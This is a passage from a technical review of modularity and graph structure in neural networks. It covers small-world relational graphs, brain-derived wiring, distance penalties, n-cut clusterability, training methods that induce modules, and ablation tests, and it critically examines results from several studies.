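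$$x_i^{(r+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)}w_{ij}^{(r)}x_j^{(r)}\Big)$$

Here $N(i)$ contains node $i$ and its neighbours, and $r$ is the round number. The weights differ from round to round, but the pattern of edges stays the same.

In a network built from the six-node graph of two triangles, unit 1 receives input from units 1, 2 and 3 of the previous layer, and unit 3 receives input from units 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each layer has 20 weights instead of the 36 in a fully connected layer. Nodes 1 and 5 are three steps apart, so a signal from unit 1 needs three layers to reach unit 5.

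In larger networks, a node stands for a group of units, or a group of channels in a convolutional network. With 64 nodes and 512 units per layer, each node has eight units and each edge is a block of 64 weights in each direction. An ordinary fully connected layer corresponds to the complete graph, which served as the baseline. The input and output layers stayed fully connected in every network.

The team generated graphs by starting with rings, as Watts and Strogatz did, and moving a varying share of the edges. They made 2.7 million graphs, sorted them into a fine grid by clustering and path length, and kept one from each occupied cell, which left 3,942. They trained a 5-layer network from each graph with five random seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They gave networks with sparser graphs wider layers to keep the amount of computation within 0.5% of the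 baseline.

### A best region, and what else varies within it

Error was lowest for graphs with $C$ between 0.10 and 0.50 and $L$ between 1.82 and 2.75. The team reports that the best graph beat the complete graph by 1.4 percentage points, although the errors in their table, 32.05% and 33.34%, differ by 1.3. Part of the gap is luck, because the best graph was selected from 3,942. If the published spreads are standard deviations across seeds, the best of 3,942 equally good graphs would appear about 0.4 points better than average by chance.

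On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the team trained five convolutional architectures with about 50 graphs each. The best graphs beat the complete graph by 0.5 to 1.2 points. Graphs that did well in one architecture tended to do well in others. For example, the correlation between results for the 5-layer network on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-34 on ImageNet was 0.66.

These results show that sparsely wired networks can learn well, but they don't isolate the effect of clustering or path length. Clustering, path length and layer width all change with density. A random graph with 64 nodes and a density of 15% has a clustering coefficient of about 0.15 and a path length of about 2.1. It therefore falls inside the best region for the 5-layer network, although its small-world index is 1. The paper's appendix reports a similar U-shaped relationship between error and other measures, including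 average degree.

Width could explain much of the gain. Under the paper's compute budget, the sparsest graphs have layers of at least 700 units instead of 512. *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020) reports that widening networks improved their performance up to a certain width, even when connections were randomly removed to keep the number of weights constant. Those networks had no small-world design. A direct test of small-world wiring would keep the degree and width constant and change only how many of the ring's edges are rewired.

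Janik and Nowak (2020), in *Analyzing Neural Networks Based on Random Graphs*, departed further from layered networks by making each node a small block of computation and letting the graph determine the order in which data passed through the network. They trained 1,020 such networks on CIFAR-10, with about the same number of weights in each, using random, small-world and hub-heavy graphs as well as graphs derived from brain scans. No classical graph measure was enough on its own to identify the best networks. Networks whose connections mostly linked nearby steps in the computation did better than those with many long-range connections, which counts against the idea that shortcuts help. Because distance here refers to steps in the computation, the result doesn't carry over directly to relational graphs.

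### Depth and communities

You's team found that the pattern also depends on depth. It was similar in 5-layer and 7-layer networks but reversed in 3-layer networks, which have only one round of messages over the graph. They suggest that sparse graphs need more rounds for their nodes to communicate fully. But they found no best region in 11-layer networks, so more rounds don't always help.

The pattern also disappeared when they trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the complete graph beat most sparse ones. When they reduced the network's width from 64 to 16 channels, sparse graphs did better again. They hypothesize that wiring matters less when a network has plenty of capacity for its task.

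Arya and Lee (2026), in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, used the same method to test the effects of communities and uneven degrees. Their graphs had 128 nodes divided into one to eight equal communities. Within each community, the edges were either random or "scale-free", meaning a few nodes had far more edges than the rest. They trained 5-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds. The complete graph had an error of 33.28%, and every scale-free graph without communities had an error at least slightly lower.

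| Graphs | Average improvement | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free, no communities | 1.3% | 3% |
| Scale-free, with communities | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Random, with communities | 2.8% | 5.3% |

The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the baseline error, so the lowest error could be 28.0% or 31.5%. Either way, adding communities to scale-free graphs hardly changed the result. The improvement for random graphs is larger, but communities can also make a graph sparser. For example, each node has 127 neighbours in a single fully connected community of 128 nodes, but only 15 within its community if that community has 16 nodes.

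Arya and Lee also varied the mixing parameter $\mu$, the share of a node's edges that lead to other communities, while keeping the expected number of edges the same. With $c$ equal communities, modularity is approximately

$$Q\approx(1-\mu)-\frac1c$$

With four communities, the modularity $Q$ is 0.75 when no edges run between communities. It falls to zero when three quarters of the edges do, as in a random graph, and to −0.25 when all of them do.

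Error fell steadily as mixing increased. With eight communities, the rank correlation between mixing and error was −0.91 for random graphs and −0.87 for scale-free ones. The best networks had a modularity near or below zero. Arya and Lee conclude that communities help if there are enough connections between them. Their results fit at least as well with the simpler reading that, among networks with the same number of edges, the less modular ones learned better.

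With eight layers and ten seeds, all the tested scale-free networks with communities did worse than the complete-graph baseline. The paper suggests that repeated rounds of messages make the nodes' activations too similar, but it doesn't measure their similarity. The plotted baseline is 33.28%, the same as for five layers. If it comes from the five-layer network, the reversal may partly reflect the difficulty of training any deeper network of this type, and an eight-layer complete graph would be the fair comparison.

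### Wiring copied from brains

You's team also built 5-layer networks from maps of cat and macaque cortex:

| Graph | L | C | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33.34 ± 0.36% |
| Cat cortex | 1.81 | 0.55 | 33.01 ± 0.22% |
| Macaque visual cortex | 1.73 | 0.53 | 32.78 ± 0.21% |
| Macaque whole cortex | 2.38 | 0.46 | 32.77 ± 0.14% |
| Best region shared by all architectures | 1.82–2.28 | 0.43–0.50 | 32.50 ± 0.33% |
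| Best graph | 2.48 | 0.45 | 32.05 ± 0.14% |

The paper calls the best artificial graphs "surprisingly similar" to brains, but none of the three brain maps falls inside the shared best region, and only the map of the whole macaque cortex falls inside the wider region for the 5-layer network. The brain graphs outperformed the complete graph, but so did many sparse graphs, and the paper doesn't compare the brain graphs with rewired versions of them.

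Similar values of $C$ and $L$ are weak evidence of similar organisation. Rudolph-Lilith and Muller (2013) re-examined widely used maps of worm and mammalian nervous systems in *Aspects of randomness in neural graph structures*. They found that simple random graph models reproduced most of the networks' measures, but a few key measures differed clearly.

Arya and Lee tested the wiring of *C. elegans*, using a map of 277 neurons. The whole network and a random sample of 131 of its neurons both had a lower error than a network of 131 neurons from the front of the worm. They see this as a sign that evolved wiring is efficient. But a random sample breaks up most local circuits, so its lower error suggests that the detailed arrangement mattered little. Density may also explain the result, because neurons close together usually have more connections with one another than randomly chosen ones do.

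*Brain connectivity meets reservoir computing* (Damicelli, Hilgetag and Goulas, 2022) compared brain wiring with random wiring of the same density in echo state networks, which are recurrent networks where training changes only the output layer. The brain wiring came from maps of human, macaque and marmoset brains, but the connection weights were drawn at random. The networks had to reproduce earlier numbers from a random series, or repeat a whole sequence on cue.

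For all three species, brain wiring did as well as random wiring but no better. When the team also assigned the largest weights to the strongest connections in the brain map, memory got worse. This deficit disappeared in larger networks if the connections between regions were varied enough.

### Penalising long connections

Researchers can give each unit a position in space and penalise long connections during training, instead of fixing the graph in advance. Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues did this in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023). According to a summary by Shakiba and colleagues, the networks became sparse, modular and small-world while still performing well.

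A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, sets out the method. Training minimises

$$\text{task error}+\gamma\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}|\,D_{ij}\,K_{ij}$$

where $W_{ij}$ is a weight, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between the two units, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last factor, $K_{ij}$, is communicability, which counts all routes between two units, with longer routes counting for less. The 100 units sit on a grid of 5 × 5 × 4. With a spacing of 1, the same weight costs 6.4 times as much between opposite corners as between neighbours, before communicability is taken into account. A long connection is especially expensive if there are already many other routes between its ends.

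The baseline networks were penalised only for the size of their weights, so they also became sparse, but nothing in their training favoured short connections. The task was to remember a goal on a small grid during a delay, then choose the option closer to it. The spatially embedded networks became more modular than the baseline networks. Sheeran and colleagues found the same in spiking networks trained to recognise spoken digits. The units in spiking networks communicate in brief pulses, like biological neurons.

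That replication supports the claim that the penalty produces modularity. It provides little evidence about whether modularity improves learning, because the team analysed networks that could reach set accuracies of over 90% on the memory task and over 45% on the digits, where chance was 5%.

A preference for short connections can also produce modularity without any learning. If each unit on the 5 × 5 × 4 grid is connected only to its immediate neighbours, cutting the grid into eight blocks gives $Q=0.59$, even though the blocks of this untrained network have no separate functions. The effect also depends on how distance is constrained. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) reports that modularity kept rising with a stronger distance penalty in networks that learn the positions of their units, but seemed to peak at a weaker penalty in the other networks. Clustering was particularly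 high in spatial networks that had no distance penalty.

The best evidence that a distance penalty can improve performance comes from Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*. They placed 131 recurrent units at random positions on a circle and allowed less than 10% of the possible connections. During training, the program regularly removed connections and added the same number of new ones, favoring short ones. The baseline networks were equally sparse and were also rewired, but without a distance penalty.

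The penalty improved accuracy across four types of recurrent network and three datasets, which covered hand gestures, handwritten digits and human movement. When one network type was studied more closely on the movement data, accuracy generally rose with a moderate penalty and fell with a strong one. Modularity and clustering were highest near the penalty strength that gave the best accuracy.

Since the number of connections was the same, sparsity can't explain this gain. But the penalty changes both the training process and the wiring, so the gain may not come from modularity. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes good weights easier to find. A useful control would shuffle the distances among pairs of units. Connections would still be penalised by different amounts, but those amounts would no longer correspond to positions in space, so they shouldn't favour local groups. The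 same caution applies to penalties meant to create clusters of weights.

The team also gave units the positions of neurons in *C. elegans*. At a moderate penalty, the networks' connection lengths were distributed similarly to the worm's, and accuracy stayed high. The networks could still have connected different pairs of neurons than the worm does.

Other tests of spatial constraints found mixed effects on learning. Beyh and colleagues trained 100 networks of each of three kinds on a memory task where chance accuracy was 33%. Unconstrained networks reached 92%. Networks restricted to receiving input in "visual" units and producing output from "association" units reached 74%, and adding brain-based distances raised this only to 76%. The distances cut the restricted networks' training from about 21,200 epochs to 11,700, but unconstrained networks needed only 4,000.

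Shakiba and colleagues, whose most accurate networks weren't small-world, provide the clearest separation of small-world structure from performance. One of their tasks was the goal-choice task described above, and chance on the other two was 50%:

| Recurrent network | Small-world index | Goal choice | Noisy motion | Respond or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | About 1 | 62.5% | About 50% | About 50% |
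| Grid positions, distance and communicability penalty | 1.5–2.5 | 62.4% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Same penalty, mouse neuron positions | 1.5–2.5 | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| Same, plus starting weights from mouse activity | 1.5–2.5 | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
| Mouse positions and starting weights, communicability matched to the mouse | About 1 | 98.5% | 88.0% | 95.1% |

The grid-based networks became small-world but learned no better than plain ones. All the networks trained for only ten epochs, so the low scores may reflect slow learning rather than a permanent limit. Starting weights made the largest difference. Shuffling those weights among pairs of neurons had no significant effect, which suggests the mouse's specific wiring wasn't responsible. However, replacing the weights with new values drawn from the same distribution reduced accuracy, and it isn't obvious why.

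### Structure that appears during ordinary training

You's team also checked whether an ordinary network develops wiring like that of their best graphs through training. They trained a fully connected 5-layer network, combined the weights of its hidden layers into a graph of 64 nodes and dropped the weakest edges at several thresholds. The graphs looked random before training and had moved towards the best region by the end, but they did not reach the best graph.

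The comparison with the untrained network rules out the architecture as the cause, but training may simply have given some groups of units larger weights overall. Thresholding would then give those groups many edges and create extra triangles, as in the simulations of Cantwell and colleagues. Comparing the graph with rewired graphs that have the same degrees would show how much of the clustering this effect doesn't explain.

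Recurrent networks without a distance penalty can also become more organised during training. Modularity increased in Sheeran and colleagues' baseline networks, though these had a penalty on their weights, which may have contributed by making the weights sparse. Beyh and colleagues trained networks with restricted inputs and outputs. Clustering and connections between modules increased early in training, then declined substantially once the networks performed well.

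## Do learned weights fall into modules?

Watanabe and colleagues were among the first to look for communities in the weights of trained networks. Ordinary modularity doesn't suit layered networks because units in the same layer share no edges. The group therefore calculated modularity on a second graph, in which the strength of the edge between two units is the number of units connected to both. Two units with the same connections then share a strong edge even though no weight joins them, and the usual formula for $Q$ works.

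The example network with three fully connected layers of four units has no groups within its layers. In the second graph, however, dividing it by layer gives a $Q$ of 0.27 instead of −0.375. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a network has learned any modules.

Their main test used data with a known structure. They merged the inputs and outputs of three unrelated small networks and trained a new network on the result. Their method recovered the three parts, and still did so almost perfectly after they linked the parts with up to seven extra bundles of connections. They then trained 300 networks at each of nine settings. At eight of the nine, more modular networks made smaller errors on new data, with a correlation of −0.61 at one of them. This relationship held only where the task itself came in separate parts. It disappeared when the three parts had strongly correlated inputs,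 and in networks trained on statistics about Japanese municipalities, where the correlation was −0.03.

The method also needs the number of communities in advance. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) treats this as a main problem and replaces the single division with a tree of nested clusters.

### The normalised cut

This early work didn't compare trained networks with untrained ones or with shuffled weights. Filan and colleagues made both comparisons, building on a preliminary version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). They score a division into $k$ clusters by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

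$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{c=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_c,\bar X_c)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_c)}$$

Here $W(X_c,\bar X_c)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave cluster $X_c$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_c)$ is the summed strength of its nodes. A lower n-cut is better. In the six-node graph, each triangle has one edge leaving it and a total degree of 7, so the n-cut is $\tfrac17+\tfrac17=0.29$. Moving node 4 into the first triangle raises it to $\tfrac{2}{10}+\tfrac24=0.70$. Splitting off node 1 alone gives $\tfrac22+\tfrac{2}{12}=1.17$, because all of its edges leave the cluster.

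Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so the team used spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem:

1. Form the matrix $I-D^{-1}A$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ has the nodes' strengths on its diagonal.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. Each one assigns a number to every node, and strongly connected nodes tend to get similar numbers.
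3. Use each node's $k$ numbers as its coordinates, and group nearby nodes with k-means, a standard algorithm that repeatedly assigns points to the nearest of $k$ centres and then moves the centres.

For the six-node graph with $k=2$, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node, so it can't help separate them. The second is 1 at nodes 1 and 2, 0.59 at node 3, −0.59 at node 4, and −1 at nodes 5 and 6. K-means then separates the two triangles.

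### How low is a low score?

Filan and colleagues used 12 clusters in most experiments. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that leaves it. If the clusters are equal in size and the edges are spread evenly, that share is 11/12, and the n-cut is $12\times\tfrac{11}{12}=11$. If no edges connected different clusters, the n-cut would be 0.

Their main networks were multilayer perceptrons with 784 input pixels, four hidden layers of 256 units and 10 outputs. Before training, these networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4. About 86% of the edge weight ran between clusters, compared with 92% if the weight were spread evenly, so the clusters were barely separated.

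The layers alone can explain the small gap. If all the weights are equally strong, cutting the network between its first and second hidden layers severs 65,536 edges and gives an n-cut of 0.34, because the first layer of weights is so large. Splitting the two parts at random into 12 clusters then gives 10.34, in the middle of the untrained range. The layers probably also explain why the results changed when the team tried two clusters. The n-cuts were 0.31 to 0.33, and no trained network did better than its shuffled versions. The algorithm had most likely found the early and late layers, which any such network has.

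The team distinguishes two kinds of clusterability. Absolute clusterability is the n-cut itself, which can be compared before and after training. Relative clusterability is how the trained network's n-cut compares with those of 50 networks made by shuffling its weights within each layer.

### Pruning, dropout and weight penalties

The table shows the results for handwritten digits (MNIST), with five networks per row. Dropout switches off random units during training. The $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalties discourage large weights, with $L_1$ based on their absolute values and $L_2$ on their squares. Pruning removed 90% of the weights.

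| Training | Pruned? | N-cut | Average shuffled n-cut | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| $L_1$ penalty | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| $L_2$ penalty | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| $L_1$ penalty | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
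| $L_2$ penalty | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Networks trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) showed a similar pattern. All the plain and dropout networks were more modular than all their shuffled versions, but only modestly. Even in the pruned dropout networks, about 70% of the edge weight ran between clusters. The 2020 version describes its networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems right for these as well.

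Much of the fall in n-cut comes from sparsity. The pruned plain networks scored about 1.4 below the untrained ones, but their shuffled versions had already fallen by 1.1, because a sparse random graph has some clusters by chance. The arrangement of the weights accounts for only about a fifth of the drop in the plain networks and nearly half in those trained with dropout.

It is surprising that dropout increases modularity, because a unit whose inputs keep disappearing might be expected to spread its weight over many of them. Lange et al. used other ways of clustering in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* and also found that dropout greatly increased modularity, while other forms of regularisation had smaller effects. They grouped units by what they respond to or by how they affect the output, and these two approaches often gave different clusters. A network can therefore be modular by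 several methods even if they don't all find the same modules.

With the $L_1$ penalty, the trained networks were far less clusterable than their own shuffles. A likely reason is that the penalty leaves a few large weights and many tiny ones. If shuffling scatters the large weights evenly, many units have only one or two strong edges and form small, nearly isolated groups. In the trained network, the large weights may be concentrated on fewer units, which are then harder to divide into separate groups.

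Small isolated groups also distorted the scores of trained networks. The n-cut counts every cluster equally, so a network divided into eleven tiny detached groups and one huge remainder would score zero. Some networks trained with the $L_2$ penalty scored near zero for this reason, and the team retrained them until the score was clearly above zero, so the $L_2$ rows describe selected networks. Retraining was defensible because the near-zero scores reflected little of the bulk of the network, but the team didn't apply the same rule to the shuffled networks. In a later experiment with the $L_1$ penalty, the shuffled networks had an average n-cut of only 0.74.

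In the 2020 version, which used four clusters and 320 shuffles, the researchers trained ten multilayer perceptrons without dropout on small greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. After pruning, only one network was more clusterable than all its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all their shuffles. The 2021 paper concludes that multilayer perceptrons trained to classify images are reliably more clusterable than 98% of their shuffles unless $L_1$ or $L_2$ penalties are used, but the earlier CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout are a clear exception.

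### Convolutional networks

The pattern largely breaks down in convolutional networks. The team trained small ones on digits and clothing, and a larger one, a version of VGG-16, on full-colour CIFAR-10. The small networks in this table classified digits:

| Network and training | N-cut | Average shuffled n-cut | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plain | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
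| Small, $L_2$ penalty | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small, $L_2$ penalty, pruned | 10.75 | 9.76 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, plain | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG, dropout and $L_2$ penalty, pruned | 6.14 | 7.99 | 4 of 5 |

No simple rule about pruning or penalties holds across all three kinds of network. The $L_2$ penalty, which did little for the perceptrons, made the small convolutional networks much more clusterable, but pruning then removed the effect. In VGG, only the combination of dropout and pruning increased clusterability. Of the two, only dropout is standard for this architecture.

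Filan and colleagues also downloaded six networks trained on ImageNet and compared each with 100 shuffles. Five had a lower n-cut than every shuffle, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower n-cut than all but one. But the differences were small, between 0.9% and 7.2% below the shuffled averages. ResNet-34 scored 6.318 against 6.375. That gap is highly significant statistically, because its shuffles varied by only about 0.001, but it is too small to be of much use to someone hoping to study the network's parts separately. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94, so its separation comes almost entirely from the parallel branches in its architecture.

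### Tasks made of separate parts

If modules form because parts of a task are independent, a task with independent parts should produce more modules. To test this, the team squeezed two digits side by side into one image. In one version, both digits were the same, and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits differed, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. The second task should encourage a network to process each half separately and then combine the results.

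The prediction held for digits. After pruning, networks that named a repeated digit had an n-cut of 8.92, against 9.04 for their shuffled versions, while networks that added two digits had 8.46 against 9.18. With clothing, where the networks added class numbers, the gaps between trained and shuffled networks were almost the same for the two tasks, at 0.35 and 0.41. For convolutional networks, the team put the two images in separate colour channels. Training on addition again lowered the n-cut somewhat, but no pruned network had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions.

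The team also trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, which the networks had to count. If different regions specialised in different kinds of image, these networks should have been more clusterable than those trained on either kind alone, but their n-cuts fell in between. Having independent parts within each image seems to make networks somewhat more clusterable, but mixing separate kinds of image doesn't.

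### What beating shuffled weights shows

If a trained network is more clusterable than shuffled copies of itself, its weights are arranged in a way that favours clusters, beyond what their sizes alone would produce. In pruned networks, this arrangement includes both which connections survive and where the larger surviving weights are. The team tested these separately by shuffling only the nonzero weights, which kept the surviving connections in place. The resulting networks were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones but less clusterable than the trained originals, so both factors contribute.

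Experiments with random images show that clusterability comes from fitting the data, not from weight updates alone. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels learned nothing. Their n-cuts stayed at untrained levels before pruning and matched those of their shuffled versions after it. With only 3,000 images and longer training, all ten networks without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions, averaging 8.75 against 9.15.

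Networks that memorised random images with random labels were about as clusterable as plain networks trained on real images, even though the random data has no subtasks. So a cluster needn't correspond to a meaningful part of the task, and the shuffle test doesn't measure whether clusters do different jobs.

Shuffling also changes every unit's strength, so part of any difference may come from strong weights being concentrated on some units. The $L_1$ networks suggest this effect can be large. A shuffle that preserved each unit's incoming and outgoing strength would be a stricter test.

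### Training for separable weights

Since ordinary training produces only weak clusters, several teams have tried to strengthen them. One of two methods tested by Filan and colleagues adds a penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the matrix used for spectral clustering. A network is easy to divide when these eigenvalues are low, and ordinary training can lower them because they change smoothly with the weights.

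The team tested the penalty on small perceptrons trained on 7×7-pixel digits, ten with the penalty and ten without. After pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven of the penalised networks were more clusterable than all their shuffles, compared with four of the others. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The team calls this a small loss, but errors rose by more than half. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the penalised networks were on average less clusterable than their own shuffles (n-cut 8.93 against 8.14).

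The other method changes only the starting weights. The researchers gave each hidden unit one of ten random tags, multiplied the weights between units with different tags by 0.6, and multiplied those between units with the same tag by 4.6. This keeps the average size of a weight the same but raises the share of weight between hidden layers that connects units with the same tag from 10% to 46%. After training and pruning, digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for shuffled versions of them, and were about as accurate as ordinary pruned networks. Because the researchers created the groups, the result shows that training can preserve modules with almost no loss of accuracy, but doesn't show that training would create them. A milder version had little effect on convolutional networks.

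Penalizing the distance between connected neurons can also make a network more modular. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that ordinary networks lack modules because nothing in training depends on the order of the neurons in a layer. They added a distance penalty and occasionally swapped neurons to shorten connections, which produced visibly modular networks on many simple tasks. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this kind of penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards.

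Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler measure that also works for language models. They divide the inputs and outputs of one weight matrix into $k$ matching clusters and calculate the share of squared weight that stays inside them:

$$C_{\text{cluster}}=\frac{\sum_{i,j\text{ in the same cluster}}W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2}$$

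This measure equals $1/k$ when the $k$ clusters are equal in size and the weights have no structure. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best split found with two clusters scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70M, a small language model, gave similar results. These results support the earlier evidence that the weights of ordinary networks are only weakly clustered.

They then reward a high value during training. They cut each layer into four equal blocks, because the initial grouping of units makes little difference in the end. A one-layer transformer trained this way solved modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) with its weights completely separated. In larger models, the separation lowers performance. When they fine-tuned Gemma, an open language model from Google, on chemistry questions, the version without the reward performed better.

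The measure has the same rescaling problem that led Filan and colleagues to normalise their weights. Rescaling a ReLU unit whose weights lie mostly inside its cluster can raise the score without changing the network's output. Part of an increase could therefore come from rescaling alone, unless both layers count towards the score or the weights are normalised first.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) independently tested the method of Golechha and colleagues and proposed an alternative that leaves the weights unconstrained. Their method divides a layer into blocks and, for each image, keeps only the block with the strongest total response active. One added term in the training loss favours a clear winner for each image, and another favours using all the blocks equally often over many images. Which block stayed active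 carried far more information about an image's class than the weight clusters did.

| Method | Task | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue penalty, pruned | 7×7 digits | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Clustered starting weights, pruned | Digits | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Rewarding weight inside blocks | ImageNet-100 | 58.8% | 57.7% |
| Rewarding weight inside blocks | CIFAR-100 | 47.8% | 49.0% |
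| One active block per image | ImageNet-100 | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| One active block per image | CIFAR-100 | 47.8% | 48.9% |

In Rossigneux and Haroun's experiments, enforcing weight clusters lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on ImageNet-100 and not at all on CIFAR-100, where the results varied by one to two points between runs. They nevertheless write that enforcing clusters damages accuracy. Their alternative reduced accuracy by about the same amount with four blocks. With 16 blocks, its accuracy fell to 56.8% on ImageNet-100, slightly below the weight-cluster method's 57.6%.

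### Weight clusters in transformers

Researchers were slow to apply the same analysis to transformers. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 forum post, explains that a weight graph like that of Filan and colleagues is hard to build for a transformer, because the number of positions attention connects varies with the number of tokens in the text, so the graph has no obvious size. The post examines activations instead and finds no strong evidence for or against modules.

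Making each attention head a node avoids the problem. Like Li and colleagues, Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, multiplies the matrices for what an earlier head writes and a later head reads, to measure how well their directions in the residual stream match:

$$C_{\text{couple}}=\frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

Here $W$ is the earlier head's writing matrix, $R$ is the later head's reading matrix, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the two heads' directions are unrelated, the average of $C_{\text{couple}}^2$ is exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream (768 in GPT-2 Small). This provides a chance level for every pair of heads without shuffling.

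In untrained models, only 2 to 3% of head pairs had an alignment more than two standard deviations above or below chance, compared with 70 to 89% in the seven trained models. Some pairs in the trained models were much better aligned than chance, and others seemed to be less aligned. In two Pythia models with public checkpoints, the strong alignments appeared within the first thousand training steps and the below-chance alignments appeared later.

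Because so many pairs differ from chance, Wang keeps as edges only those that stand out among pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers. In GPT-2 Small this leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible edges, a total that counts each pair of heads in different layers three times because the later head can use the earlier one's output in three ways. The Louvain method divides the heads into five communities, and the division was stable across ten runs with different random seeds. Each community spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so the modules aren't just groups of neighbouring layers, unlike the two-cluster divisions of perceptrons. However, the chance level applies to single pairs, and a stable division doesn't show that the graph divides more cleanly than a rewired graph with the same degrees would.

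All these methods assume that modules consist of whole units or heads. A network could instead have independent parts that each involve many neurons at once. For example, two separate channels with strengths of 3 and 1 become the following weight matrix if one rotates both the inputs and the outputs by 45 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

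A change of coordinates can make every input of a matrix connect to every output, even though the matrix still contains two independent channels. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines whether changing coordinates can reveal modules that are not visible in a network's individual neurons. The search needs an untrained or shuffled network as its baseline, because one can always rotate a set of activations until its coordinates are uncorrelated, whatever the network has learned.

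## Does a module in the graph do a distinct job?

A group of units can be strongly connected without doing a distinct job. Even networks that memorised random labels formed clusters of weights. The best evidence that a group is functionally specialised comes from ablation, which means disabling the group and measuring what the network loses.

### Double dissociation

Ablating one group of units isn't enough to show that it does a distinct job. Suppose a network scores 95% on two tasks, and disabling group A lowers its score to 60% on task 1 but only to 93% on task 2. Group A may serve task 1 specifically, or task 1 may be more fragile, so that disabling any group of that size would lower its score more.

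We can find out by looking for the opposite case. If disabling group B lowers task 2 to 60% and leaves task 1 at 93%, fragility can't explain both results. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as the strongest evidence that two functions depend on separate parts of the brain.

If groups A and C can both do a job, disabling either one alone doesn't impair performance, so a double dissociation test misses both. The test also doesn't identify the job, because two groups that do exactly the same calculation on different inputs would pass.

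### Two modules with adjustable cross-links

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021), Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman of Imperial College London tested whether modular wiring produces specialisation. They built a recurrent network from two sub-networks of 100 neurons, each densely connected internally. Each sub-network receives a picture of one handwritten digit. The network has to name one sub-network's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other's if not. The sub-networks therefore have to communicate, but each needs to know only whether the other's digit is odd or even, which takes a single bit.

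The experimenters set the share $p$ of possible cross-connections that the network can use, from a single connection in each direction up to all 10,000. Modularity follows directly from $p$. A share $1/(1+p)$ of all connections lies inside the sub-networks, and the null model expects half, so

$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac12=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

They measured specialisation in three ways, each time comparing a sub-network's link to its own digit with its link to the other digit:

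- They passed each sub-network's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, froze the trained network, and retrained only the last weights to name one of the digits.
- They searched for the 5% of weights that were best at naming one digit, and counted how many of them lay in each sub-network.
- They checked how similar a sub-network's activity was for pairs of inputs that had one digit in common.

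| Share of cross-connections | Connections each way | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6% | 1,760 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 11% | 1,100 | 0.40 | Begins to rise substantially on the weight measure |
| 1% | 100 | 0.49 | Begins to rise on the other two measures |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.4999 | Highest on all three |

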